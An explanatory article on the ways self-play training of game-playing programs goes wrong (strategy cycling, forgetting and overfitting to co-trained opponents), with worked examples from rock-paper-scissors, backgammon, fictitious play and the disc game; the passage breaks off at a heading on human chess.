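# Strategy cycling, forgetting and overfitting to co-trained opponents in self-play

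## What is self-play, and in what three ways can it go wrong?

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against a copy of itself, either the current version or one saved earlier in training. The program improves by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a reward, such as a win. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit the method with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. They also warn that training can settle on inferior strategies.

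Self-play has been prone to three failures since its early days. The program can cycle through strategies that beat one another. It can lose the ability to beat opponents it once beat. It can also learn to play well only against the opponents it trained with.

### How a program learns from its own games

Arthur Samuel's checkers program from the 1950s is an early example of self-play. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reports that Samuel had little success having the program learn while playing both sides, so he split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula for scoring positions after every move, while Beta kept one formula for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and three black marks triggered a drastic change to its formula. After 28 games, people who played the program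 rated it a better-than-average player.

Samuel also found that when the opponent played badly, a position would often turn out better than the program's formula had predicted, and the program would mistakenly revise the formula to match. He dealt with this by making the corrections smaller whenever a position turned out better than predicted.

TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, learned by playing against itself. Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that a single neural network picks the moves for both sides. After each roll of the dice, the network scores every legal move, and the program plays the one with the best expected outcome for the side whose turn it is. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that earlier estimates of the outcome move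 closer to the latest one. At the end of the game, the algorithm uses the actual result in place of the latest estimate.

The network's weights started random, so its first games were nonsense and could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. But after 200,000 games it played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Tesauro then gave the network hand-made descriptions of the board as extra input, and a later version lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

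Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, suspected that this success owed more to the opponent than to the learning algorithm. They tested the idea with about the crudest algorithm available. Their first champion was a network whose 3,980 weights were all zero. In each round, they added random noise to the champion's weights to create a challenger, which played the champion a few games. If the challenger won clearly enough, they shifted the champion's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40 per cent of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human preferences.

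Pollack and Blair then had the champion and challenger each play a third network, frozen at an early, middle or late stage of the first run. Against the weak early network, learning was fast at first but slowed once the learner was winning most of its games. Against the strong late one, it was very slow at first because the learner hardly ever won. Using the current champion as the third player worked better than using any of the frozen networks. Pollack and Blair think this is because self-play supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage, which keeps the chance of winning near 50 per cent, where each result gives the most information.

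The dice in backgammon also helped, because they push games into positions that the network's moves alone would not have reached. Tesauro warned that in a game without chance, self-play might explore only a narrow range of positions and produce "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results". According to Pollack and Blair, this can happen because a learner facing an equally able opponent can keep its weaknesses from being exposed by staying in familiar positions, for instance by steering every game towards a draw. They say that most self-taught programs before TD-Gammon developed eccentric, brittle strategies that did badly against experts.

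Self-play later succeeded in Go and chess, which have no dice. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of a program for the video game StarCraft II, traces the history of self-play from TD-Gammon to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. Self-play can therefore succeed without chance, but the weakness Tesauro warned about did not go away.

### The terms

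A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. "Always play rock" is a policy for rock-paper-scissors, and TD-Gammon's network, combined with the rule of playing the move it scores highest, is a policy for backgammon. "Strategy" means the same thing when it refers to the whole game. A *checkpoint* is a frozen copy of the agent from some point in training, such as one saved after every thousand games. *Latest-self training* is self-play in which the current version is the only opponent, as in TD-Gammon.

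We write *u*(A, B) for the average score of policy A against policy B, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A game is *zero-sum* if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so that *u*(A, B) = −*u*(B, A). A game is *transitive* if *u*(A, B) > 0 and *u*(B, C) > 0 together imply *u*(A, C) > 0. A contest to name the higher number between one and ten is transitive, since nine beats six, six beats two and nine beats two. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum and non-transitive.

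The *best response* to an opponent is the policy that scores highest against it. If an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to always play paper, which wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and so gains 0.25 a round on average. The *exploitability* of a policy A is the most that any opponent can win against it on average, or the maximum of *u*(B, A) over all policies B. It is 0.25 for the opponent in this example and 1 for "always play rock".

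A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. At the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option a third of the time, and that policy has zero exploitability.

*Elo*, a rating scale used in chess, converts the difference *D* between two players' ratings into an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 100 points above another should score about 64 per cent.

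### Telling the failures apart

A *strategy cycle* is a sequence of policies in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. Training is cycling when it moves the agent around such a sequence. One can detect this by checking the order of the agent's policies to see whether dropped strategies return. *Forgetting* means losing the ability to beat an old opponent because training no longer includes it. One can detect it by tracking a single network's results against opponents it once beat. *Overfitting to co-trained opponents*, meaning those that learned in the same training run, is visible only when the agent plays opponents from outside that run.

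In practice, these failures often occur together. DeepMind says forgetting can set off a cycle, with the agent "chasing its tail". But each can also occur alone, as some invented examples show.

Suppose a war game begins with each side secretly choosing a plan: attack early, defend, or build up an economy. Defence repels the early attack, the economy outgrows the defender, and the early attack destroys the economy. A network carries out all three plans flawlessly, but during training its preferred plan changes from attack to defence, then to economy, then back to attack. Each new version beats the one before, yet the agent ends up with the plan it started with.

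This is a case of cycling alone, without forgetting or overfitting. The economy version does lose to the attacking version, which the defending version had beaten, but any cycle among one network's own checkpoints involves losing a win in this way. The network still has the skill, because it beats the early attack as well as ever when made to choose defence. A different set of training opponents could not have preserved every win, since no policy in this game beats all three plans. The network also does at least as well against opponents from another training run, who choose among the same plans, as it does against its own earlier versions.

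Forgetting can occur without cycling or overfitting. Suppose the fifth version of a chess network opens with a risky gambit. The sixth version learns the refutation, and later versions stop playing the gambit. By version 50, the gambit has been missing from training games for so long that adjustments for other positions have overwritten the refutation, and version 50 loses to version 5. A single policy could have beaten both the old opponent and the newer ones, and regular practice against version 5 would have preserved the refutation. If each version beat its predecessor, versions 5 to 50 formally make up a strategy cycle, but training never repeats it because no later version returns to the gambit. Agents from other runs don't play the gambit either, so version 50 does as well against them as against opponents from its own run.

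Overfitting can occur in a run that shows no cycling or forgetting. Suppose every version of a Go network begins by fighting over the corners. Version 50 beats every earlier version, and no abandoned strategy returns. Then a network from a separate run plays in the centre from the start, reaches positions that version 50 has almost never encountered in training, and wins. This loss isn't a case of forgetting, because version 50 never learned to beat such an opponent.

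In all of these runs, each new version beats the one before it, which looks like steady progress if that is the only result tracked. Elo ratings can make the progress look even greater. If every version scores 64 per cent against its predecessor, each step adds 100 points, so version 11 is rated 1,000 points above version 1. The formula then predicts that version 11 would score more than 99 per cent against version 1, but if the two have never played, version 11 may well lose.

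Pollack and Blair met a mild form of this in their first backgammon run. A challenger had to win three games out of four to replace the champion, and the champion's win rate against PUBEVAL rose from zero to about 33 per cent over 20,000 rounds. It then began to falter, even though challengers were winning their matches more often than before. Pollack and Blair attributed this mainly to luck, since four games are too few to separate two similar players, and they raised the number of wins required. The case is not evidence of a cycle, but it does show that wins over the previous version can become more frequent while results against an outside opponent falter.

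### The same failures in competitive coevolution

Researchers in competitive coevolution described these problems in the 1990s. They use a computer to evolve two populations against each other, such as robot predators and robot prey, by keeping and varying the individuals that do best against the other side. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) treat coevolution and self-play as two names for one method in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*. In both, researchers hope for an arms race in which every improvement on one side forces an improvement on the other.

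Nolfi and Pagliuca use Thomas Miconi's distinction between three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against opponents from earlier generations, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents. An agent that cycles or forgets makes local progress without lasting historical progress. An overfitted agent may make both local and historical progress without making global progress.

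That last combination has appeared in an experiment. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano asked whether arms races really arise in artificial evolution. In one version, they tested each generation only against recent opponents, and in another, also against the champions of earlier generations. According to Miconi and Channon's *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, robots that had faced the old champions were clearly better at beating their ancestors' opponents, yet in some conditions they lost to robots that had evolved without that practice. Miconi and Channon's *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm* attributes this to selection against a growing archive of past champions, which fits the agents to the history of one particular run.

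Simione and Nolfi (2019) looked back over earlier coevolutionary experiments and found that the most common outcome was cycling, in which similar strategies were "abandoned and rediscovered over and over again". The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs had listed an endless cycle in 1979 as one of four ways a natural arms race might go.

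## Why does training against the latest self go in circles?

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always switches to the best response to its latest version cycles through the three moves forever, and each new version wins every round against the one it replaces. The table shows the payoff *u* for the move on the left against the move at the top.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
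| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the first version always plays rock. Paper scores highest against rock, so the second version always plays paper. By the same rule, the third always plays scissors and the fourth always plays rock, which makes it identical to the first. A chart of each version's score against its predecessor would show a perfect 1 every time. But exploitability would also stay at 1 throughout, because every version loses every round to some move.

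An agent that starts with a mixture of moves will usually still cycle. If the first version plays rock 40 per cent of the time and the other two moves 30 per cent each, paper scores 0.1 a round against it, rock 0 and scissors −0.1. The best response is to play paper every time, which starts the cycle. The agent avoids the cycle only if it starts exactly at the equilibrium of one third each, where all three moves score zero and no change would improve its score.

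### Learning in small steps

A network in training doesn't jump to a best response. Each update shifts its probabilities slightly towards the moves that scored well. A standard model of this kind of change is the *replicator dynamic*, which biologists use to study evolution. Each move's probability grows in proportion to its current size, multiplied by the difference between that move's score and the policy's average score. Let *r*, *p* and *s* be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. An agent facing a copy of itself scores zero on average, so the equations are:

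d*r*/d*t* = *r*(*s* − *p*)

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(*r* − *s*)

d*s*/d*t* = *s*(*p* − *r*)

Rock becomes more likely while the agent plays scissors more often than paper, and likewise for the other two.

Under these equations, the policy circles the equilibrium without getting any closer. The usual measure of distance here is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence of the policy from one third each is −ln 3 − ⅓ ln(*rps*), so it depends only on the product of the three probabilities. The relative growth rates *s* − *p*, *r* − *s* and *p* − *r* add up to zero, so the product and the divergence stay constant. If an agent starts with 50 per cent rock and 25 per cent each of the others, the probability of each move will swing between 50 and about 19 per cent for ever. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared*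 (2020) gives a version for several players, in which a weighted sum of their divergences stays constant.

The replicator dynamic runs in continuous time, but a computer has to update in separate steps. The discrete counterpart is the *multiplicative-weights update*. It multiplies the probability *x*ᵢ of each move by a factor that depends on the move's score *u*ᵢ, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

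new *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ e^(ε*u*ᵢ) / Σₖ *x*ₖ e^(ε*u*ₖ)

Here ε is the step size. With ε = 1, we start again from 50 per cent rock, 25 per cent paper and 25 per cent scissors. Against a copy of this policy, rock scores 0, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. The multiplied values are 0.500, 0.321 and 0.195. Dividing by their sum, 1.016, gives 49.2 per cent rock, 31.6 per cent paper and 19.2 per cent scissors. Repeating the calculation gives the following policies.

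| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | KL divergence from equilibrium | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.057 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.492 | 0.316 | 0.192 | 0.072 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.418 | 0.157 | 0.094 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.607 | 0.182 | 0.155 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.142 | 0.103 | 0.755 | 0.403 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.869 | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.763 | 0.80 |

After 14 updates the agent has completed one cycle. Rock is again its most common move, with paper and scissors almost level, but rock's share has grown from 50 to 87 per cent. Each version scored above zero against the one before it, yet version 14 only breaks even against version 0. Version 14 is also much easier to exploit, since the best opponent can now win 0.80 a round instead of 0.25.

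The outward drift happens because the strategy is updated in separate steps. In this game, each update raises the KL divergence by the logarithm of the total used for rescaling. That total was 1.016 in the first update, and it is above 1 whenever the moves score differently. This is because the exponential function curves upwards, so a positive score raises a move's factor by more than an equal negative score lowers it. Smaller steps reduce the drift per lap roughly in proportion but never remove it.

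*Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) proves that this happens in every two-player zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, one that uses every move. Unless play starts at an equilibrium, it moves towards the boundary, where at least one move's probability is close to zero. If the equilibrium is unique and the steps are small enough, at least two of the probabilities fall below any threshold, however small, and then recover past a fixed level, infinitely often, so the players keep nearly abandoning moves and then taking them up again. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) independently proves that play moves towards the boundary. Its argument also covers players with different or decreasing step sizes, and related algorithms such as gradient descent.

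*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) found the same circling in a family of continuous-time learning rules. Each player chooses the mixture of moves that maximizes its total payoff so far minus a penalty for relying on only a few moves. One choice of penalty gives the replicator dynamic. If a zero-sum game has a fully mixed equilibrium, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often.

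Their proof uses two facts. First, the learning rule preserves volume in the space of accumulated payoffs, so a set of nearby starting points can never shrink to a single point. Second, a quantity similar to the KL divergence stays constant, which keeps the path bounded. Together, these facts imply that the path must return close to where it started.

If no equilibrium uses every move, players gradually drop the moves that no equilibrium uses and then circle among the rest. They settle down only if the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no randomness. For example, if two players each name a number from one to ten and the higher number wins, both end up naming ten.

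These rules all have low *regret*, meaning that a player's average score approaches what the best fixed move would have earned in hindsight. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that regret can be low whether learning settles or circles for ever, although researchers often take low regret as a sign that learning is working.

The circling depends on the update rule. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018) analyses an "optimistic" form of multiplicative weights, which also uses the previous round's scores. This change makes the KL divergence shrink, so the policy itself approaches equilibrium.

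### When beating the latest self is progress

Training against the latest self works very well in some games but goes in circles in others. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference by splitting the payoff into two parts. The result applies to symmetric zero-sum games, in which both sides have the same options, and it treats whole agents, such as trained networks, as the strategies.

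Give each agent *v* a rating *f*(*v*), equal to its average score against all the agents under consideration. The *transitive part* of the payoff between *v* and *w* is the difference in their ratings, *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*). The *cyclic part* is whatever remains:

*c*(*v*, *w*) = *u*(*v*, *w*) − [*f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*)]

Every agent's average score in the cyclic part is zero. The cyclic part is *u*(*v*, *w*) minus the rating difference *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*), and both of these average to *f*(*v*) over all opponents *w*. The first does so by definition, and the second does so because the ratings average to zero in a zero-sum game.

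Suppose agent A beats agent B by 0.4 a game on average, B beats agent C by 0.4, and C beats A by 0.1. If we count each agent's game against itself as a draw, A averages (0 + 0.4 − 0.1)/3 = 0.1, B averages 0 and C averages −0.1. We can then split the results as follows.

| Match | Average result | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B against C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
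| C against A | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Beneath a modest difference in skill lies a game of rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 0.3.

If a game has only a transitive part, winning margins add up. Suppose version 2 beats version 1 by 0.1 and version 3 beats version 2 by 0.1. Version 3 then beats version 1 by 0.2, because *f*(*v*₃) − *f*(*v*₁) is the sum of the two steps. A gain against the latest version is therefore an equal gain against every other opponent. Additive margins are a stricter condition than transitivity as defined earlier, which concerns only who wins. Elo satisfies this condition if one measures results by the logarithm of the odds of winning, which is proportional to the difference in ratings.

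In such a game, the same agent is best whoever the opponent is, but the opponent can still affect how fast an agent learns. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that self-play suits these games because it keeps supplying an opponent of similar strength, which agrees with what Pollack and Blair found in backgammon.

In a purely cyclic game, no agent is better than any other on average, so any gain a new version makes against the latest one is offset by losses against others.

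The three-agent game has both parts, and latest-self training with exact best responses still cycles. The best response to A is C, the best response to C is B, and the best response to B is A. Training leaves A, the agent with the highest rating, because C beats A by 0.1. The cyclic part of their match, 0.3, is larger than the 0.2 difference in their ratings. If the difference were 0.4, A would beat C by 0.1 and training would stay at A. Real games combine the two parts in different proportions.

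### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues use a simple geometric game to show what gradual training does when the payoff is purely cyclic. In their *disc game*, each agent is a point on a disc. An agent at *v* = (*v*₁, *v*₂) scores

*u*(*v*, *w*) = *v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁

against an agent at *w* = (*w*₁, *w*₂). The score equals the distance of *v* from the centre, multiplied by the distance of *w* from the centre, multiplied by the sine of the angle between them. An agent beats any opponent from which it lies less than half a turn clockwise, and its margin is greatest at a quarter turn. The agent at the centre draws with everyone. Rock, paper and scissors fit into the game as three points spaced evenly around a circle in clockwise order.

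Suppose an agent at *v* moves in the direction that most improves its score against an opponent at *w*. Differentiating the score gives the direction (*w*₂, −*w*₁), which depends only on the opponent's position. In latest-self training the opponent is also at *v*, so the agent moves in the direction (*v*₂, −*v*₁). This is at right angles to the line from the centre to the agent, so the agent circles the centre clockwise.

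Suppose the circle has a radius of 1. The agent's winning margin over its starting version grows to 1 after a quarter of a lap, then shrinks to zero at half a lap. During the second half, the agent loses to its starting version, although it still beats each immediate predecessor. If the agent added up its small gains over each predecessor, the total for one lap would be 2π, or about 6.3, but its real gain would be zero because it ends where it began.

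*Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gap between apparent and real progress has a geometric meaning. The gains around any loop of agents in the disc game sum to twice the area the loop encloses. Wide loops are therefore the most misleading, while progress along a straight line is real. The paper also shows that a group of agents contains no cycle if a rubber band stretched around them would leave the centre outside. Training confined to such a group would bring lasting progress even in a purely cyclic game.

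With steps of finite size η, the circle becomes an outward spiral. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the centre by 1 + η². The new version also beats the previous one, with a score of η times the squared distance before the step. The wins therefore grow as the agent moves away from the unbeatable policy at the centre, until it reaches the edge of the disc.

Lechon-Alonso and colleagues prove that almost any symmetric zero-sum game is a sum of disc games, provided one describes the agents by suitable new coordinates. In their example, 800 agents played a version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. A single disc game accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the agents' results against one another.

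A network in training doesn't necessarily trace a circle. The change of coordinates stretches distances, so a small change to the network's weights may be a large step in one part of the disc and a tiny one elsewhere. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues obtain exact circles only when they train directly in the disc-game coordinates.

### Fictitious play

The classic fix is to respond to the opponent's whole history of play instead of its latest version. In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses the best response to the mixture of moves the opponent has played so far. *Fictitious self-play* applies the same idea by training the agent against a uniform mixture of all its earlier versions.

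Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works through an example in rock-paper-scissors. Each player chooses the best response to the other's past moves. Both break ties by preferring rock to paper and paper to scissors, so they always make the same move. They play rock in the first round, when there is no history, and paper in the second, because it beats rock. In the third, the history is half rock and half paper, and paper is still the best response. In the fourth, paper and scissors tie, so they play paper again. The history then holds three papers and one rock, which makes scissors best. They play scissors for five rounds from the fifth round on, then rock for seven, paper for nine, and so on through the odd numbers.

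The runs get longer because the history keeps growing, so it takes more and more rounds of a new move to change which response is best. After 900 rounds there have been 30 runs, and the players have chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. The average policy is therefore 31.1 per cent rock, 33.3 per cent paper and 35.6 per cent scissors. An opponent who knew these percentages could win at most 0.022 a round on average.

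But the players have played only scissors for the last 59 rounds, and they are about to play rock 61 times in a row. After 90,000 rounds the exploitability of the average has fallen to 0.0022, and the latest run of a single move is 599 rounds long. Fictitious play has made the average strategy hard to exploit, but the move the players make in any given round still cycles and has an exploitability of 1.

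Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average approaches equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. In the rock-paper-scissors example, exploitability falls in proportion to 1/√*t* after *t* rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always converges at least that quickly. Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample in 2014, but it relied on an adversary breaking ties to slow convergence.

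Wang constructed a game in which ties occur only in the first round. It consists of three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors plus one extra move that starts play. The players cycle within one copy for a long time before moving on to the next, and play in each copy cancels some of the progress made in the others. Exploitability after *t* rounds falls no faster than 1/*t*^(1/3), so a tenfold improvement takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

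### Deploying the last policy or the average

The guarantee for fictitious play therefore covers the average of all the policies in a run, whereas people who train a network usually deploy the last one. In the rock-paper-scissors example, stopping after 900 rounds would give an agent that always plays scissors, and stopping 30 rounds later would give one that always plays rock. An opponent who noticed this could beat either agent every round. The average policy barely changes over those 30 rounds.

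The same holds for gradual learning. Under the replicator dynamic, rock's probability ends each lap where it started, so its growth rate, *s* − *p*, must average zero over the lap. Paper and scissors therefore have equal average probabilities. The same argument applies to the other pairs, so each move's probability averages exactly one third over the lap.

The multiplicative-weights example above comes fairly close to this. The average of the 14 policies before the last is 33 per cent rock, 29 per cent paper and 38 per cent scissors. The best opponent could win 0.09 a round against that mixture, compared with 0.80 against the last policy. However, Cheung notes that the standard analysis of multiplicative weights with a constant step size doesn't show that the average ever reaches equilibrium. It only bounds the remaining regret by an amount proportional to the step size.

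One can deploy an average by saving the checkpoints, picking one at random before each game and using it for the whole game. Averaging the networks' weights generally doesn't produce the same policy. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues note that the theorems justify expecting good behaviour only on average over a long training run, not at any single moment in it.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three methods that train against mixtures of earlier agents, giving each method the same training budget. They used two highly cyclic games. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides ten coins among three areas, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. In a variant of Lotto, players position resources to attract nine customers. Self-play did worst in both games when it was judged by its last agent.

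They then evaluated self-play using all the agents it had produced, rather than only the last, and scored each method by the best mixture of its agents. Self-play was still the worst in Lotto, but by a smaller margin. In Blotto it slightly outperformed two of the other three methods. So at least in Blotto, training against the latest self had found useful strategies, and much of its poor result came from keeping only the last agent. Because the test used the best mixture of past agents, it doesn't show that a uniform average would have done as well.

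Averaging can make an agent weaker in other games. In the contest to name the higher number, an agent that has learned to name ten never loses, while a mixture that includes its early versions sometimes does. Even in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium mixture wins only as often as it loses against an opponent that always plays rock, whereas always playing paper would win every round. The last policy is the better choice when a game is mainly transitive, and the average is safer when the game is mainly cyclic and the opponent can adapt.

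### Games in which the average cycles too

Robinson's guarantee holds only for two-player zero-sum games. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley described a game outside that class in which the average never settles either. In one version, two players each choose a number from one to three. The first player scores 1 if the numbers match. The second scores 1 if their number comes right after the first player's, with one coming after three. Otherwise, a player scores 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each number with equal probability.

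Suppose both players start with 1. The second player gains by switching to 2, and the first then gains by switching to 2 as well. They switch in the same order to 3 and then back to 1, so the six pairs of choices form a loop: (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3), (3, 1) and back to (1, 1).

Under fictitious play the players go round this loop, spending longer on each pair than on the one before. In rock-paper-scissors each run on a pair is two rounds longer than the last, so the latest run's share of the history shrinks, from 7 per cent after 900 rounds to less than 1 per cent after 90,000. In Shapley's game each run eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the previous one. The latest run then stays at around a third of all the rounds played, which is enough to keep the average from ever settling.

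Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, say that Shapley's result overturned a widely held belief that learning justifies expecting people to play a Nash equilibrium. They determined which cycles are stable under the replicator dynamic and under best-response dynamics, a continuous-time relative of fictitious play. A cycle is stable if play from slightly different starting points still ends up following it. Any cycle that is stable under one dynamic is also stable under the other, so whether learning is abrupt or gradual doesn't affect which cycles last. They also found an efficient test for whether a given cycle is stable, although finding a cycle to test may take much longer.

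Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a loop is stable, whatever the exact payoffs, if no player can gain by leaving it. Such loops don't need the test. Shapley's loop is one of them, because at each of its six pairs only one player can gain by switching, and only by moving to the next pair. The result covers games with any number of players, including one that James Jordan published in 1993, in which three players with two moves each settle into a six-step cycle.

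In games like these, cycling can be better for the players than equilibrium. Exactly one player scores at each step of Shapley's loop, so their combined payoff is 1 per round, compared with an average of two thirds at equilibrium. But the average of past play no longer approaches an equilibrium, so fictitious self-play has no general guarantee of reaching one in games with three or more sides, or in two-player games that aren't zero-sum.

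## How cyclic are the games that people play?

Chess, Go and StarCraft II are partly transitive and partly cyclic. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that such games share a common shape. If you stacked all of a game's strategies by strength and made each level wider the more cycles it contained, the stack would look like a spinning top, with a narrow base, a very wide middle and a narrow tip at the best play. NeurIPS accepted the work as a borderline paper for its novel perspective.

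The base consists of strategies that lose as reliably as possible, for instance by resigning at once, so a beginner who is trying to win is already above it. At the tip of a game like chess or Go, where both players see the whole board, there is a strategy that never loses overall if it plays each opponent once with each colour. No strategy beats it, so it can't belong to a cycle. The claim about the middle is less obvious, and Czarnecki and colleagues support it with a theorem.

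### Cycles built from signals

A game is *n-bit communicative* if each player can send the other *n* bits of information through their moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ messages. According to Theorem 1 of the paper, for any table of wins, draws and losses among 2ⁿ strategies, such a game has strategies that produce exactly those results.

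The proof shows how to build them. Each strategy has a number, which it encodes in its opening moves. Both players then know which strategy they are facing, so they look up the result in the table and play to bring it about.

In chess, one move by each player is enough signalling to create a cycle of length 20. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 possible replies, so a player's first move can identify which of 20 strategies they are using. Strategy 1 resigns when it meets strategy 2, strategy 2 resigns when it meets strategy 3, and so on up to strategy 20, which resigns when it meets strategy 1.

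According to Czarnecki and colleagues, tic-tac-toe players can send each other 5.58 bits through their moves, which is enough to produce any table of wins and losses among 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits. Each player can take 180 of the board's 361 points and encode a message in the order they fill them. There are 180 factorial possible orders, or about 2¹⁰⁹⁴, and either player can still resign afterwards, so the messages can determine the result. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

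But the strategies in the proof deliberately resign games, and training that rewards wins would soon remove these resignations. The theorem shows that Go contains enormous cycles, but not that training goes near them. AlphaZero is a reason to doubt that training has to. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) lists AlphaZero among the programs that train only against their latest version, yet AlphaZero became superhuman at Go.

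### How large a population must be

Training against several earlier strategies at once is one way to get out of a cycle. To work out how many it takes, Czarnecki and colleagues define a *layered game*, in which all the strategies can be sorted into layers so that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. From the top down, the layers grow or stay the same size until the largest one, then shrink or stay the same size. Any finite game fits this definition if all its strategies go into a single layer, so the definition is only useful for games with many layers.

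A cycle always lies within one layer. A cycle that spanned layers would require a strategy from a lower layer to beat one from a higher layer, which is impossible.

By Proposition 3, if a population contains a complete layer and nothing from above it, an agent can beat every member only with a new strategy from a higher layer. A strategy from a lower layer would lose to every strategy in the complete layer, and one from the same layer would already be in the population and can't beat itself.

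A population of fixed size will reach this point if it is at least as large as the layer it occupies. Suppose each newcomer replaces the oldest member. The newcomer has to beat the best member, so it never comes from a lower layer than that member. As long as newcomers keep coming from the same layer, each must differ from the current members. Eventually the population contains the whole layer, and the next newcomer has to come from a higher one.

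Suppose a layer contains seven strategies, numbered 0 to 6 and arranged in a circle. Each beats the strategies one, two and four places behind it and loses to the other three. A champion in the layer above beats all seven but is hard to find, so training reaches it only when none of the seven qualifies.

If the population consists of strategies 0 and 1, strategy 2 beats both and replaces 0. Strategy 3 then beats 1 and 2, strategy 4 beats 2 and 3, and training keeps going around the circle forever. If the population instead consists of strategies 0, 1 and 2, none of the other four strategies beats all three, so training has to find the champion.

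The result also depends on the criterion for adding a new strategy. If a new strategy only has to beat the population on average, even five members aren't enough to stop the cycling. Strategy 5 loses to 0 and 2 but beats 1, 3 and 4, so it can join a population of strategies 0 to 4. With six members, the remaining strategy wins three matches and loses three, so it can't join.

| Population size | Newcomer must beat every member | Newcomer must beat the population on average |
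|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Can circle for ever | Can circle for ever |
| 3 to 5 | Reaches the champion | Can circle for ever |
| 6 or more | Reaches the champion | Reaches the champion |

Proposition 3 guarantees an escape only from seven members upwards, so a much smaller population may be enough in practice.

The guarantee has no practical value for Go because the cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies lies within one layer, and no computer could store a population that large. If a small population makes progress in Go, training must bypass almost all of the widest layer, and the proposition doesn't explain why it would.

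### Measuring cycles in a table of results

Go and chess have too many strategies to list, so researchers sample players and tabulate their results against one another. Such a table rarely divides neatly into layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues use a looser method called *Nash clustering*. They treat the table as a game in which each side picks one of the sampled players, and calculate its Nash equilibrium. The players with nonzero probability in that equilibrium form the first cluster. They then remove those players and repeat the calculation on the rest. If there are several equilibria, later studies choose the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly.

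In a table without cycles or draws, each cluster contains one player, because the best remaining player beats all the others. Rock, paper and scissors form a single cluster of three. The size of a cluster therefore measures how cyclic the game is at that level of strength.

Clusters are less strict than layers. A higher cluster is better overall, but its members don't necessarily beat every strategy in the clusters below, so Proposition 3 doesn't apply exactly. For example, suppose we add a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that beats rock but loses to paper and scissors. The equilibrium still plays the original three moves a third of the time each, so the fourth move goes into the second cluster, even though it beats rock, which is in the first.

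Czarnecki and colleagues found the spinning-top shape in games including Hex, Go, tic-tac-toe and StarCraft II, using only programs as players. For the board games, they varied a program's strength by changing how far ahead it searched or how many simulated games it ran before each move. For StarCraft II, they used agents from AlphaStar's training.

### Human chess

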